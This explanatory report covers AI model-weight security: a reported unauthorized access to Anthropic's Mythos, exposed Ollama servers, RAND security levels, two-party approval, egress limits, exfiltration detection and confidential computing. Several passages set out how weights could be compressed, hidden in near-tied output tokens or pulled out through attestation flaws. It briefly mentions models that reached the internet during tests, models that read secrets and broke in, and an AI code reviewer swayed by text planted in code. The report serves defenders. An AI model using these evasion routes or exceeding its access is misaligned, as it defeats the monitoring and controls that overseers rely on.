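Anthropic has not published the results of its investigation, so this explanation is inferred. The group guessed the model's location and used the contractor's access to get in. They presumably needed both, since guessing the location would not have worked without a valid login, and a contractor with a login could not have reached the model without knowing its location. The failure was that a permission granted for evaluating some models also worked for Mythos.

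Per-object authorization, with a list of the people allowed to use Mythos, is therefore the check most likely to have stopped them. Nobody has published the facts needed to tell how detailed that list had to be.

If the vendor had no role in testing Mythos, a list of approved companies would have been enough to block the contractor. If the vendor had a role but the contractor did not, the list had to name individuals, and the vendor's platform had to either pass each person's identity to Anthropic or enforce the list itself. If the platform sent all its requests with one shared key, Anthropic could not have distinguished the contractor from the vendor's other staff.

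A third possibility is that the contractor was an approved Mythos tester who let friends in. Per-object authorization would not have stopped that, although a credential tied to the contractor's device would have made sharing harder. This version fits the evidence poorly, since an approved tester would normally have been told where the model was, without needing to guess. The claim that the group could use other unreleased models, if true, also suggests that a permission was too broad.

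An unguessable address might also have stopped the guess, but a contractor who works on the same platform every day has many chances to come across one in a log or a colleague's script. The access list would have worked even if Anthropic had published the address in its announcement.

Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach needed only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". His conclusion that access controls are a policy and not an architecture is too sweeping. A written rule about who may use Mythos is a policy, but a server that looks up each person before it answers is part of the architecture. The group's success suggests that the rule existed without the lookup, at least on the vendor's platform.

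Some security specialists objected more to the group having access for two weeks than to how it got in. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Jake Williams argues that if the model were as dangerous as Anthropic's marketing implied, going without world-class anomaly detection would be "wildly irresponsible". Anthropic's statement refers to a report of unauthorized access, which suggests but does not prove that the company learned of the group from journalists.

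The group would have been hard to detect from its requests. According to the source, its members chose dull tasks to avoid attention, and a request for a simple website looks the same from anyone. Comparing the accounts that used Mythos with a list of those allowed to use it would have been far easier, and would have exposed the group on the first day. But a company that has such a list may as well use it to block unauthorized accounts in the first place.

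David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he estimates that thousands of people at the partner organizations had access, and says that if a few hobbyists got in, China has too. His view that a leak was almost inevitable is reasonable, since any of those people could misuse or lose a login. His claim about China is speculation, but state intelligence agencies also recruit contractors and read stolen data, so a route that a Discord group found in a day would have been open to them.

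Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes a broad security effort. Starting in early April, the company cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and required its internal services to verify each other's identity. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic attributes the effort to the growing use of agents and the value of Mythos to well-resourced attackers. The statement does not mention the Discord group or list any per-model checks on vendors' staff. It acknowledges that the work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, but it does so when discussing models that reached the internet during tests in July.

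### Model servers with no login

Many people run open-weight models on their own machines without authentication. Ollama, a popular program for this purpose, requires no password by default but accepts requests only from the same computer. Changing one setting lets the owner use the model from elsewhere, but it may also let anyone on the internet use it.

Strangers can find a home computer or a rented server even if it has no published name, because the older and still most common type of internet address has only 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion values. Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman showed in 2013 that a single ordinary machine could scan nearly all of them in under 45 minutes. Several companies now run such scans continuously and sell searchable lists of what they find.

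Cisco's security group Talos used one of these lists in 2025 and found more than 1,100 exposed Ollama servers. About a fifth had models ready to answer requests from strangers. In January 2026, SentinelLABS and Censys reported about 175,000 exposed Ollama machines in 130 countries. Nearly half could call tools, so their models could run code or operate other software.

Talos ran a quick search to demonstrate a method, while SentinelLABS and Censys counted every machine that appeared over 293 days, including many that were online only briefly. The two counts therefore don't show a 150-fold increase in a few months. The larger count better indicates how common the mistake is, though fewer machines would have been exposed on any single day.

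Most of these servers run models whose weights anyone can download, so a stranger gains little beyond free computing power. The risk is greater if the owner has fine-tuned the model on private documents, or if its tools can reach the owner's files. An open LiteLLM gateway, like those Shriki found, is a more valuable target because it holds keys to commercial models.

Owners can fix the problem in minutes by restoring the default setting or putting a login page in front of the server. But a login page can stop working unnoticed, as it did at METR, so owners have to test it from outside the network, and again after each software change.

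## Second approvals and outflow limits for stored weights

A company can guard model weights more tightly than most of its data because few people need to read them and the files are very large. Customers and most employees need only a model's answers, whereas a customer database is useless unless support staff and billing programs can open it. The 956 secrets that OpenAI's models read in July would fit in roughly 100 kilobytes, which can leave a network in a fraction of a second. A frontier model can take up a terabyte or more, ten million times as much, so a company has a chance to slow or notice the transfer.

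A file's large size helps protect it from theft only if something limits how fast data can be transferred out. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, so a determined group may well be able to steal that much data where there is no such limit.

### Fewer copies and fewer readers

A company has to protect every copy of its weights, so RAND's recommendations start with reducing the number of copies. At SL2, researchers may still copy weights between servers, but the company must search its network for copies that break the rules. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, such as one each for training, research and serving, and nobody can freely make another copy. A copy for a new data center needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. OpenAI found a stray checkpoint six days after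 locking down the others in July. An inventory of where its weights were stored would have made that search easier.

The SL3 benchmark also caps the number of people by what they can do with the weights:

- Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, on a server that limits how much output they can take away.
- Up to 50 may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.
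- Up to 20 may make copies.

All access is temporary, and outside services have no access. These caps allow more readers than the "low tens" that some of RAND's experts demanded. RAND addresses that dispute by proposing to restrict what each reader can do, so that the number of readers matters less.

For most work, people can use approved functions that never reveal the weights, such as one that accepts text and returns text. The security team has to examine each function for indirect leaks. If a function returns a single weight per call, for example, a program could call it a trillion times to copy the weights. RAND acknowledges that much existing software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights, so researchers would have to rewrite their tools or work in the isolated room.

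### Anthropic's two-party control

Even a short list of readers is dangerous if one stolen account is enough. Two-party authorization addresses this with software that refuses a request until a second person approves it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a system, which the company had in place when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An employee who needs access to weights goes through four steps:

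1. The employee logs in with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason, which the approver can check and investigators can read later.
3. A second person approves the request when the employee makes it. A manager's general permission from last spring does not count.
4. The system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically.

The last step matters most when an engineer has no open request, because an intruder who takes over the engineer's account then gets no access to weights. Anthropic adds that fewer active permissions leave its security staff with less to monitor.

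Suppose an intruder has a 1 percent chance of taking over any given account in a year. Without a second approval, the intruder needs only the engineer's account, so the risk from that account is 1 percent. If an approver refuses every unexpected request, the intruder needs both accounts, and the risk falls to 1% × 1% = 0.01%. But if the approver approves 90 percent of such requests, the intruder can send one from the engineer's account, and the risk is about 1% × 90% = 0.9%, almost as high as without a second approval.

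An intruder who is refused can also try again, and at that approval rate there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of two requests is approved. A refusal should therefore trigger an alert, or at least a phone call to the engineer.

The 0.01 percent figure applies to one particular pair of accounts. In many companies any member of a group can approve any other member's request, so an intruder can use whichever two accounts turn out to be weakest. With the same 1 percent chance per account, the risk depends heavily on the size of the group:

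| People who can request and approve | Chance of losing at least one account | Chance of losing at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.4% |

The 1 percent figure is invented, but the pattern does not depend much on it. Cutting the group from 100 people to 10 makes losing at least one account about seven times less likely and losing at least two about 60 times less likely. Second approvals therefore work much better in a company that has reduced the number of people who can read the weights.

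The table is also based on the optimistic assumption that accounts are compromised independently. A malicious software update can reach every laptop in a team on the same day. LiteLLM's October intruder held several employees' tokens at once. If taking over one account raises the chance of taking over the second to 20 percent, the risk of losing both is 0.2 percent instead of 0.01 percent.

RAND's SL4 benchmark requires at least 24 hours between a proposal to change the code that controls access to weights and its approval, so an intruder with several employees' devices cannot propose and approve a change while everyone is asleep. The delay would be a nuisance for daily access requests, but this code should not change often.

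### Ways around an approval

A second approval protects only the route to the weights that it covers, and anyone who can change the approval software can also turn the requirement off. RAND warns that people can bypass it through a "force" option in the software, another path to the same files, or ordinary security flaws.

Anthropic's report describes several measures against such bypasses. Some changes to code repositories that contain weights or security systems need additional reviews, each change must carry a cryptographic signature, and a named team is responsible for each critical part. Employees' computers run only approved programs, which makes it harder for malicious software to take over an approver's laptop. Decoy systems alert the security team when someone accesses them, though many of RAND's experts thought decoys ineffective. Partners that run Anthropic's models must have equivalent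 controls, including approval rules for access.

Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. This saves reviewers' time and reduces the risk that a tired reviewer will approve changes without checking them properly. But an AI reviewer is a doubtful substitute for the second human reviewer, because text in the code under review can influence it, and every copy of the model may make the same mistake.

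These measures are among more than 100 controls that Anthropic designed to protect against attackers less capable than top state intelligence services. At the time, 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the 5 percent that RAND suggests for SL3. The report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the remaining work, but doesn't give their number. One forgotten exception, such as one for an automated backup program, could let an attacker copy the weights despite all the controls in the table above.

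### Limits on outgoing data

If an intruder gets past the approvals, the company can still limit how fast the weights leave. An egress limit caps the data that may leave a protected environment in a given time, and its effect follows from simple division:

time to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ permitted rate

A one-terabyte model is a million megabytes, so copying it out at one megabyte a second takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. If a thief can shrink the file to a tenth of its size, the copy takes about 1.2 days.

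The outflow limit must cover the whole environment, because an intruder can split a file among machines. If 100 servers may each send one megabyte a second, together they can send out a one-terabyte file in under three hours.

Even 11.6 days is shorter than either incident described earlier. Thieves used METR's key for about three weeks, and they copied data from TiDB Cloud for 28 days. A company that detects theft no faster would need a limit that makes the copying take months, so RAND's examples are much stricter than a megabyte a second.

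| Permitted outflow | Full one-terabyte file | Copy 10 times smaller | Copy 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 1.2 days | 2.8 hours |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's SL5) | 20 months | 2 months | 6 days |
| 5 percent of the file a year (RAND's SL4) | 20 years | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 1 percent of the file a year (RAND's SL3) | 100 years | 10 years | 1 year |

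The SL3 limit covers only the servers on which researchers run their own code, although it looks like the strictest. The SL4 limit covers every continuous connection between the protected environment and the outside. Hardware has to enforce it, for example through cables that cannot carry more even if an intruder controls all the software. The SL5 limit applies to a network with no outside connection, where several people must review anything that leaves. It is a fixed amount, so it becomes stricter as models grow.

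RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 such accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. But an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months, or two months for a copy one-tenth the size. Together, the 50 quotas allow 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of the model, compared with 1 percent in RAND's own example. A company that uses individual quotas therefore also needs to cap their total.

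In May 2025, Anthropic described its outflow limits as "preliminary" and more experimental than its other controls. The report does not give the permitted rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it would take to remove the weights. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until it would be very difficult for a thief to remove the weights before someone noticed. Setting a limit had already been useful because it forced staff to find out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic also described the limits as a step toward networks with no outside connection, in case weights eventually need them.

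RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about egress limits, which some considered extremely useful and compatible with normal work, and others considered ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views can be right about different systems. Little data needs to leave the storage for an unreleased model, but a server that answers millions of customers has to send data out constantly.

### How much smaller a stolen copy could be

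A company that sets an outflow limit has to guess how far a thief could shrink the file. RAND advises assuming a tenth of the actual size or, preferably, less. One reason is that models still work fairly well with 4 bits per weight, whereas developers commonly use 16. Another is that some models consist of many specialized parts, and a thief might find a quarter of them useful.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026) tested how much further a thief could compress a model's weights by accepting a damaged copy and paying to restore it afterwards. They measured the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25 percent.

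| Model | Copy compared with the original | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14 times smaller | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 28 times smaller | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7 times smaller | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 11 times smaller | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The paper claims that a thief could shrink weights 16 to 100 times with minimal loss. Its measurements support only the lower end of that range, and only for the smaller model, where the exact ratio is nearer 14. The larger model lost much more, but the researchers used a twentieth as much data to restore it, so the comparison does not show that larger models are harder to shrink. The researchers suspect that larger models are easier to shrink. They estimated that a model with 70 billion weights might be shrunk 160 times, based on how closely the shrunken weights matched the originals, but they did not test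 what the smaller copy could do.

Frontier models are far larger than the two in the table, and a single exam may miss damage to the skills that make a stolen model valuable. But the one good result exceeds RAND's tenfold allowance. Until someone publishes tests on much larger models, it seems reasonable to set a limit that still works against a copy 100 times smaller. To delay the theft of a one-terabyte model by a year, the limit would be ten gigabytes a year, or about 317 bytes a second.

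Brown and colleagues also estimated how much compression would help a thief who smuggles a model the size of GPT-4 out through a public service, a little in each answer. On their assumptions for a text-only service, the full weights would take about 6,000 days, and a copy 32 times smaller about 188. If defenders have a 0.1 percent chance of noticing each day, as they assumed, the thief has a 0.2 percent chance of finishing undetected with the full weights and an 83 percent chance with the smaller copy. If the daily chance of detection is 1 percent, the 83 percent falls to 15. The inputs are rough guesses, but the results show that better detection can offset much of what a thief gains from compression.

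If the same service also sends each user one image a day, the estimate for the smaller copy drops from 188 days to about four, because images contain far more data than text. Brown and colleagues suggest running image and voice generation on separate machines, so that the servers that hold the language model's weights need to send only text.

Attempts to make the weights themselves harder to shrink gained only 3 to 10 percent. Hiding a mark in the weights that records where and when the company made that copy worked better, and the mark was still readable after further training. It cannot stop a theft, but a company could use it to identify which of its copies had leaked. Nobody tested whether the mark would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

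### Making room for customers' answers

A limit of 317 bytes a second may suit a storage system, but it is too low for a popular endpoint. A service that sends out a terabyte of answers a day needs an average of 11.6 megabytes a second, about 36,500 times as much. An intruder who could replace all of that traffic with weights could remove a one-terabyte model in a day. A company can shrink the legitimate traffic and lower the limit accordingly, or check that the outgoing data is the model's output.

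Redwood Research's 2024 essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made an early case for reducing the data that leaves the data center where a secret model is stored. A company would put the secret model in an inner data center and a weaker model, whose theft would do little harm, in both the inner center and an outer one. When the secret model produced an answer, the inner center would send only the information that the weaker model could not have predicted. The outer center would use its copy of the weaker model to reconstruct the full answer and pass it to the customer. Customers' questions and most of the model's intermediate reasoning would never have to leave the inner center.

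The essay estimated that a company's best model might generate roughly as many tokens (word fragments) over its lifetime as it has weights. If compression reduced each token to a tenth of a bit, all the model's answers could take up less space than its weights. The essay gave the idea a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and a 60 percent chance of at least being a useful line of defense.

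In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) have since used a small model trained on similar conversations to compress text losslessly to about 9 percent of its size. That is more than a bit per token, over ten times the rate hoped for in the essay. Asking the large model to rewrite its answers more concisely reduced the size to 3 or 4 percent on a set of mathematics problems, but the customer then receives a different text.

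They also had a small model, Claude Haiku, ask a stronger one, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions before answering the customer, so that only ten bits had to leave the protected servers. On problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger model could solve, this fixed 23 to 72 percent of the failures on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Much of the gain on the easier tests came from Haiku checking its own work, since it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. Customers who pay for a frontier model are unlikely to accept this in general, but it might suit a model too dangerous to serve any other way.

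Compression therefore helps, but not enough for the strictest limits. Reducing a terabyte of daily outflow to 9 percent of its size still leaves 90 gigabytes, and a copy one-hundredth the size of a one-terabyte model takes up only 10 gigabytes.

### Telling answers from smuggled weights

An intruder who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers by changing some of the words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes to detect this by repeating the model's calculation. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and picks one using random numbers. If the company fixes those numbers in advance, the model's choice is almost fully determined. A separate, trusted server can then work out which token the model should have picked and compare it with the one the customer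 received. Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it, and the company can check just a sample.

Chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so even an uncompromised server sometimes picks a different token when two are nearly tied. An intruder can hide data in those near-ties, so checking limits the leak but cannot stop it. In tests on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues estimated that their method would leave an intruder less than 0.5 percent of the traffic for hiding data. If a server sends a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

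The 200-day estimate is for a thief who takes the full file. A copy 14 times smaller would take about two weeks to steal, and one 100 times smaller would take two days. The method also fails if the intruder controls the trusted server, so that server needs stronger protection than the machines it checks.

A detector also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found unexpected tokens in 41 to 87 percent of honest answers, depending on the model. They tested a rule that raises an alarm whenever the 2025 method rates any single token as dangerous. It flagged nearly every stream of 250 honest answers and completely missed the simpler of two attacks. The 2025 paper had deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so the test counts more against this crude rule than against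 the method itself.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead keep a running score. It starts at 1, and after each answer the detector multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the detector reacts. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 2. A suspicious answer then multiplies the score by 2.8, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. If one answer in ten is suspicious, as expected, the average factor is exactly 1 and the score does not tend to rise. If half are suspicious, the score typically passes the alarm level of 200 after about 13 answers.

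On honest traffic, the chance that such a score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the detector runs. Another 0.5 percent covers the chance that the estimate of q is wrong, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1 percent. The guarantee holds only while customers' questions and the server's software stay similar to those used for the estimate. The full detector keeps seven scores at once, because a mismatch between two nearly tied tokens is weaker evidence than a mismatch where the right choice was clear.

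In tests on four open models, the detector raised no false alarms. It caught every simulated stream from an intruder who did not know the random numbers, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knew them and used only the closest ties was much harder to catch. On one model, the detector missed leaks of up to 0.03 bits per token over all 250 answers in each test.

At that rate of 0.03 bits per token, a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, or very roughly 250 billion tokens, would leak about a gigabyte a day. Leaking a full one-terabyte model would take about three years, and a copy 100 times smaller would take less than two weeks. The intruder would have to tamper with every answer, though, and a detector that checks billions of answers might notice tampering that it missed in 250. But one of the 52-character Azure keys described earlier could leak in about 9,000 tokens,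 the length of a long article. Neither outflow limits nor this kind of checking can protect passwords and keys, so a company should keep them off the servers that run its models.

An intruder may also not need to copy the weights. Redwood Research points out that someone who controls the servers could use the model there, unsupervised, until the company notices.

### What developers have published

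OpenAI's published designs, described earlier, restrict where data may go more than how much may leave. A list of approved destinations would not have slowed a theft through the package service, because that service was on the list. A cap on volume would have slowed the theft, but it would not have hindered the models' actual break-in, which required only short commands. A company therefore needs both controls.

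Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2025 safety frameworks are more general, describing what each company wants to achieve but not how its approvals or limits work. Google DeepMind's recommends RAND's security levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities, and Meta's restricts access to a model in its highest risk category to a small number of experts.

Anthropic has further reduced standing access since its 2025 report, as described above. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap includes preventing model theft among its aims, though its 2026 safety policy describes roadmap items as public goals, not hard commitments. Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, is an author of all three papers on compressing and checking model output. The papers report experiments and do not reveal which of these methods, if any, Anthropic uses on its servers.

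Published descriptions like these are summaries, and outsiders can rarely test them. Anthropic says outside auditors reviewed an early design of its controls and suggested important improvements, and that it hires specialists to simulate attacks. Its 2025 report does not include their findings. RAND's SL4 benchmark describes a more direct test, in which a program inside the protected environment constantly tries to send data out and a team looks for routes the program has missed.

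Companies have a fair reason to keep some details private, since a thief who knows the exact outflow limit can stay just below it. An outside auditor could still confirm how many people can read the weights, how often approvers refuse requests, and whether the limit would make stealing even a copy one-hundredth the size of the original take at least a year.

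## Encrypted weights and approved hardware

Even if nobody can copy weights out of storage, a company still has to load them onto the machines that run the model, which often belong to a cloud provider. Encryption protects the file on disk and as it crosses the network, because a thief without the key gets only scrambled data. But a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and on an ordinary server an administrator who controls the operating system can read them in memory.

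Software can calculate directly on encrypted data, but very slowly. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on confidential model serving, cites a system that runs a language model this way at about 0.2 tokens a second, so a 750-word answer would take well over an hour. AI companies have therefore turned to confidential computing, which decrypts the weights only inside a part of the machine that the machine's administrators cannot read.

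### How a server earns the key

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a machine. Hardware blocks the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from reading the TEE's memory, and switches off the debugging tools that could reveal its contents. The hardware also provides attestation, signed evidence from a chip about which hardware and software are running.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how these features can protect a model on someone else's server. In simplified form, the process has seven steps:

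1. **Encryption.** The AI company encrypts the weights and stores the file with the cloud provider. A key service holds the decryption key.
2. **Launch.** The server starts a small loader program inside the TEE. The loader contains no secrets, so the provider may inspect its code.
3. **Measurement.** The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the startup software and the loader. Changing a single character of the loader would produce a different hash.
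4. **Signature.** The loader creates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs a document containing the measurements and the temporary public key.
5. **Check.** The key service verifies the signature and compares the measurements with its list of approved software.
6. **Release.** If they match, the key service encrypts the decryption key so that only this loader can open it, and sends it over.
7. **Decryption.** The loader decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the accelerators, the chips that do most of the model's calculations.

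If an administrator changes the loader so that it also saves the weights to disk, the measurement in step 3 changes and the key service refuses at step 5. An administrator who instead ran the approved loader and intercepted the message in step 6 could not open it.

Identity services in zero-trust designs also check a program before issuing a certificate, but they are software, so someone who controls the machine can tamper with them. Confidential computing performs that check in hardware.

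| Who or what | Ordinary server | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud staff with administrator access | Can read the weights | Can read only the encrypted file |
| Host operating system | Can read the weights | Cannot read the protected memory |
| Chip maker | Must build a sound chip | Must also isolate the memory and keep the signing keys safe |
| Key service | Not needed if the server stores the key | Decides which machines get the key |
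| Approved code | Can leak the weights | Can still leak the weights |

The first two rows show what the company no longer has to trust, and the last three show what it must still trust. The design also protects the weights only while the model is running. An unencrypted backup or a forgotten training checkpoint, like the one OpenAI found in July, would make all seven steps pointless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted weights once the encrypted copy is ready, or training the model inside a TEE.

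### Guarding the key service and the approved list

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The cloud provider's service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the AI company's administrator account there can edit the rules and decrypt the weights. The provider could technically do the same, although the design is meant to prevent this. Running the key service on the AI company's own machine avoids these risks, but the company has to build it securely and make sure it checks attestation documents correctly.

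The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. Such a service is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage and lose the key when they shut down.

For especially risky models, the company can keep the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. This should be practical for a stable deployment, because a server loads the weights once and may then run for weeks.

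The approved list also needs to be kept up to date. If a company replaces a flawed loader but leaves the old version on the list, an attacker can start the old version and get the key. A matching measurement shows which program is running, but not that the program is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting everyone involved inspect the source code and build the program independently. If their copies match the published one, nobody added code during the build.

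The measurement can also be incomplete. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw in Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages, where the measurement left out configuration tables that tell the operating system which hardware is present. An attacker who controlled the host could have changed these tables and read protected memory while the attestation still looked valid. Meta fixed the flaw by checking the tables' signatures at startup. This system protected users' messages, and the same mechanism is used to protect model weights.

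### From Anthropic's loader to Nvidia's chips

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which accompanied the 2025 report, describes a system the company was building. Most of the server software stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often without affecting security. A small loader runs on a separate virtual machine and accepts only programs with a signature showing that several engineers reviewed the code.

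This version leaves more in the trusted set than the full design does. Methods for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established, so Anthropic still relied on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Anthropic described the work as early-stage and made no promises about products.

*AI Security Priorities* reports that by July 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI were working to bring confidential computing to production on Azure, and Amazon and Anthropic were doing the same on Amazon's cloud. It still calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems substantial. After its June summit, the Confidential Computing Consortium described the technology as already a foundation for production AI, but the consortium is an industry group that promotes confidential computing and has a reason to be optimistic.

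Nvidia's accelerators since the H100 have a confidential mode that encrypts data traveling between the main processor and the accelerator, and keeps outside software from reading the accelerator's memory. But *CloakLM* points out that the weights in that memory are not encrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Someone who can read the memory chips directly may therefore still get the weights.

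The protected area is also limited in size. According to *CloakLM*, the largest one available is a single rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. Connections between racks need separate encryption, and if a model is spread across many machines, a single machine without confidential computing breaks the protection.

### What SL5 would require of a chip

The SL5 Task Force has turned such gaps into a list of demands. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a preliminary draft in March. Under it, an accelerator must:

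- prove its identity with a key installed during manufacturing
- block the host machine's access to its memory without relying on the host's software
- encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators
- run only authorized code
- resist or detect physical tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data

According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because their memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the main processor. Even approved code can leak the weights if an attacker combines harmless operations into a harmful sequence. Thiergart and colleagues suggest allowing only fixed sequences that the company has checked in advance. They also urge AI companies to negotiate with chip makers now, since security features take years to develop and are hard to add later.

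In addition to its chip measures, the draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building and have a physical cap on outgoing data. Larger transfers have to be made on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart left open whether a company could still run a model under SL5. The draft allows it, but only on a network with no outside connection. Its main example is a company that is close to automating its own AI research and may gain more from internal use than from sales to customers. Serving the public from an SL5 system would require a different design.

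The task force now has about 100 people on its technical side and wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. A NIST workshop on data center security included talks on the draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026).

### Secure weight modules

A secure weight module would put the weights and all the calculations that use them inside one sealed device. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a chip with no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. Outside software could send it requests to run the model but would have no command for reading the weights. Fixed wiring would keep the weight storage separate from the area for inputs and outputs, and an independent monitor would stop the chip if it did anything unexpected.

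A trusted execution environment can depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. A simpler device has fewer places for flaws, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it doesn't leak the weights. Banks and certificate issuers already use sealed devices to protect cryptographic keys. Those devices contain fairly simple chips, but one built for model weights would need something close to a full AI accelerator.

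The proposal is several years from production. Leading firms estimate that resistance to tampering by the most capable states will take 18 months to four years to develop. The agenda's suggested target is a performance loss of less than 10 percent.

The experts behind the agenda ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and weight modules eighth, but neither made their top ten for cost-effectiveness. Their support is also not fully independent of the Anthropic report, because Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, employs three of the agenda's authors.

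### Weights on a customer's own machines

Some customers, including governments, want to run closed models on machines they control. Once the weights are on those machines, the AI company normally has only a contract to protect them. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this situation. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says it "protects the model from the customer".

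The manifest is the AI company's signed list of conditions that a machine must meet. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the check works. The customer's machine first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. It then returns attestation evidence tied to that challenge, so nobody can reuse evidence from an earlier launch. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, including whether any have been revoked, and encrypts the key for that launch.

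If the conditions change, the AI company can withdraw permission by refusing the next key request. The approved software also has to stop running and delete any weights the machine has already decrypted, because refusing a key does not erase them.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence, because it runs both sides in a single ordinary program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 cases in the public test suite pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. The tests show that the protocol's logic works as written, though a company would still have to test the machines it plans to use.

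### Hiding the weights without a trusted chip

*CloakLM* scrambles the arrangement of a model's weights in memory. Normally, the layers are stored in order in large continuous blocks, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out how the pieces fit together. *CloakLM* loads the layers in random order and scatters their pieces across memory. The serving software finds the pieces using a map that the thief doesn't have. The tool also fills idle capacity on the connection between processor and accelerator with meaningless traffic, which slows copying.

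The researchers tested *CloakLM* on open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Without it, they reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory in about eight hours. With it, they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time. When the scrambling was infrequent, it did not measurably slow the model's answers, but the extra traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte.

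These results are encouraging but narrow. The tests used attacks that assume an orderly memory, and *CloakLM* predicts that determined attackers will adapt. A second test used simulated traffic interception and a small image-style network instead of a language model. The meaningless traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes. At that rate, a thief could still copy a terabyte in about three hours.

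*CloakLM* also relies on the host's operating system being trustworthy, an assumption that confidential computing is designed to avoid. The administrator described at the start of this section can read the map and put the weights back in order. The tool could still make theft harder for an outsider who reaches the memory another way. It works on ordinary hardware and can be combined with confidential computing, where accelerators hold the weights unencrypted.

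### Physical attacks

In autumn 2025, researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks on trusted hardware. All three require physical access to the server. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The first two worked only on machines with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail defeats the latest protections from Intel and AMD.

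Nvidia's confidential mode relies on those processors, so TEE.fail also undermines its attestation (SecurityWeek). According to the researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025), attackers who extract the signing keys can run AI workloads with none of the promised protections. A machine could then pass the check in step 5 while running a loader that leaks the weights. The Weight Custody Manifest has the same weakness, since its broker cannot distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a stolen key.

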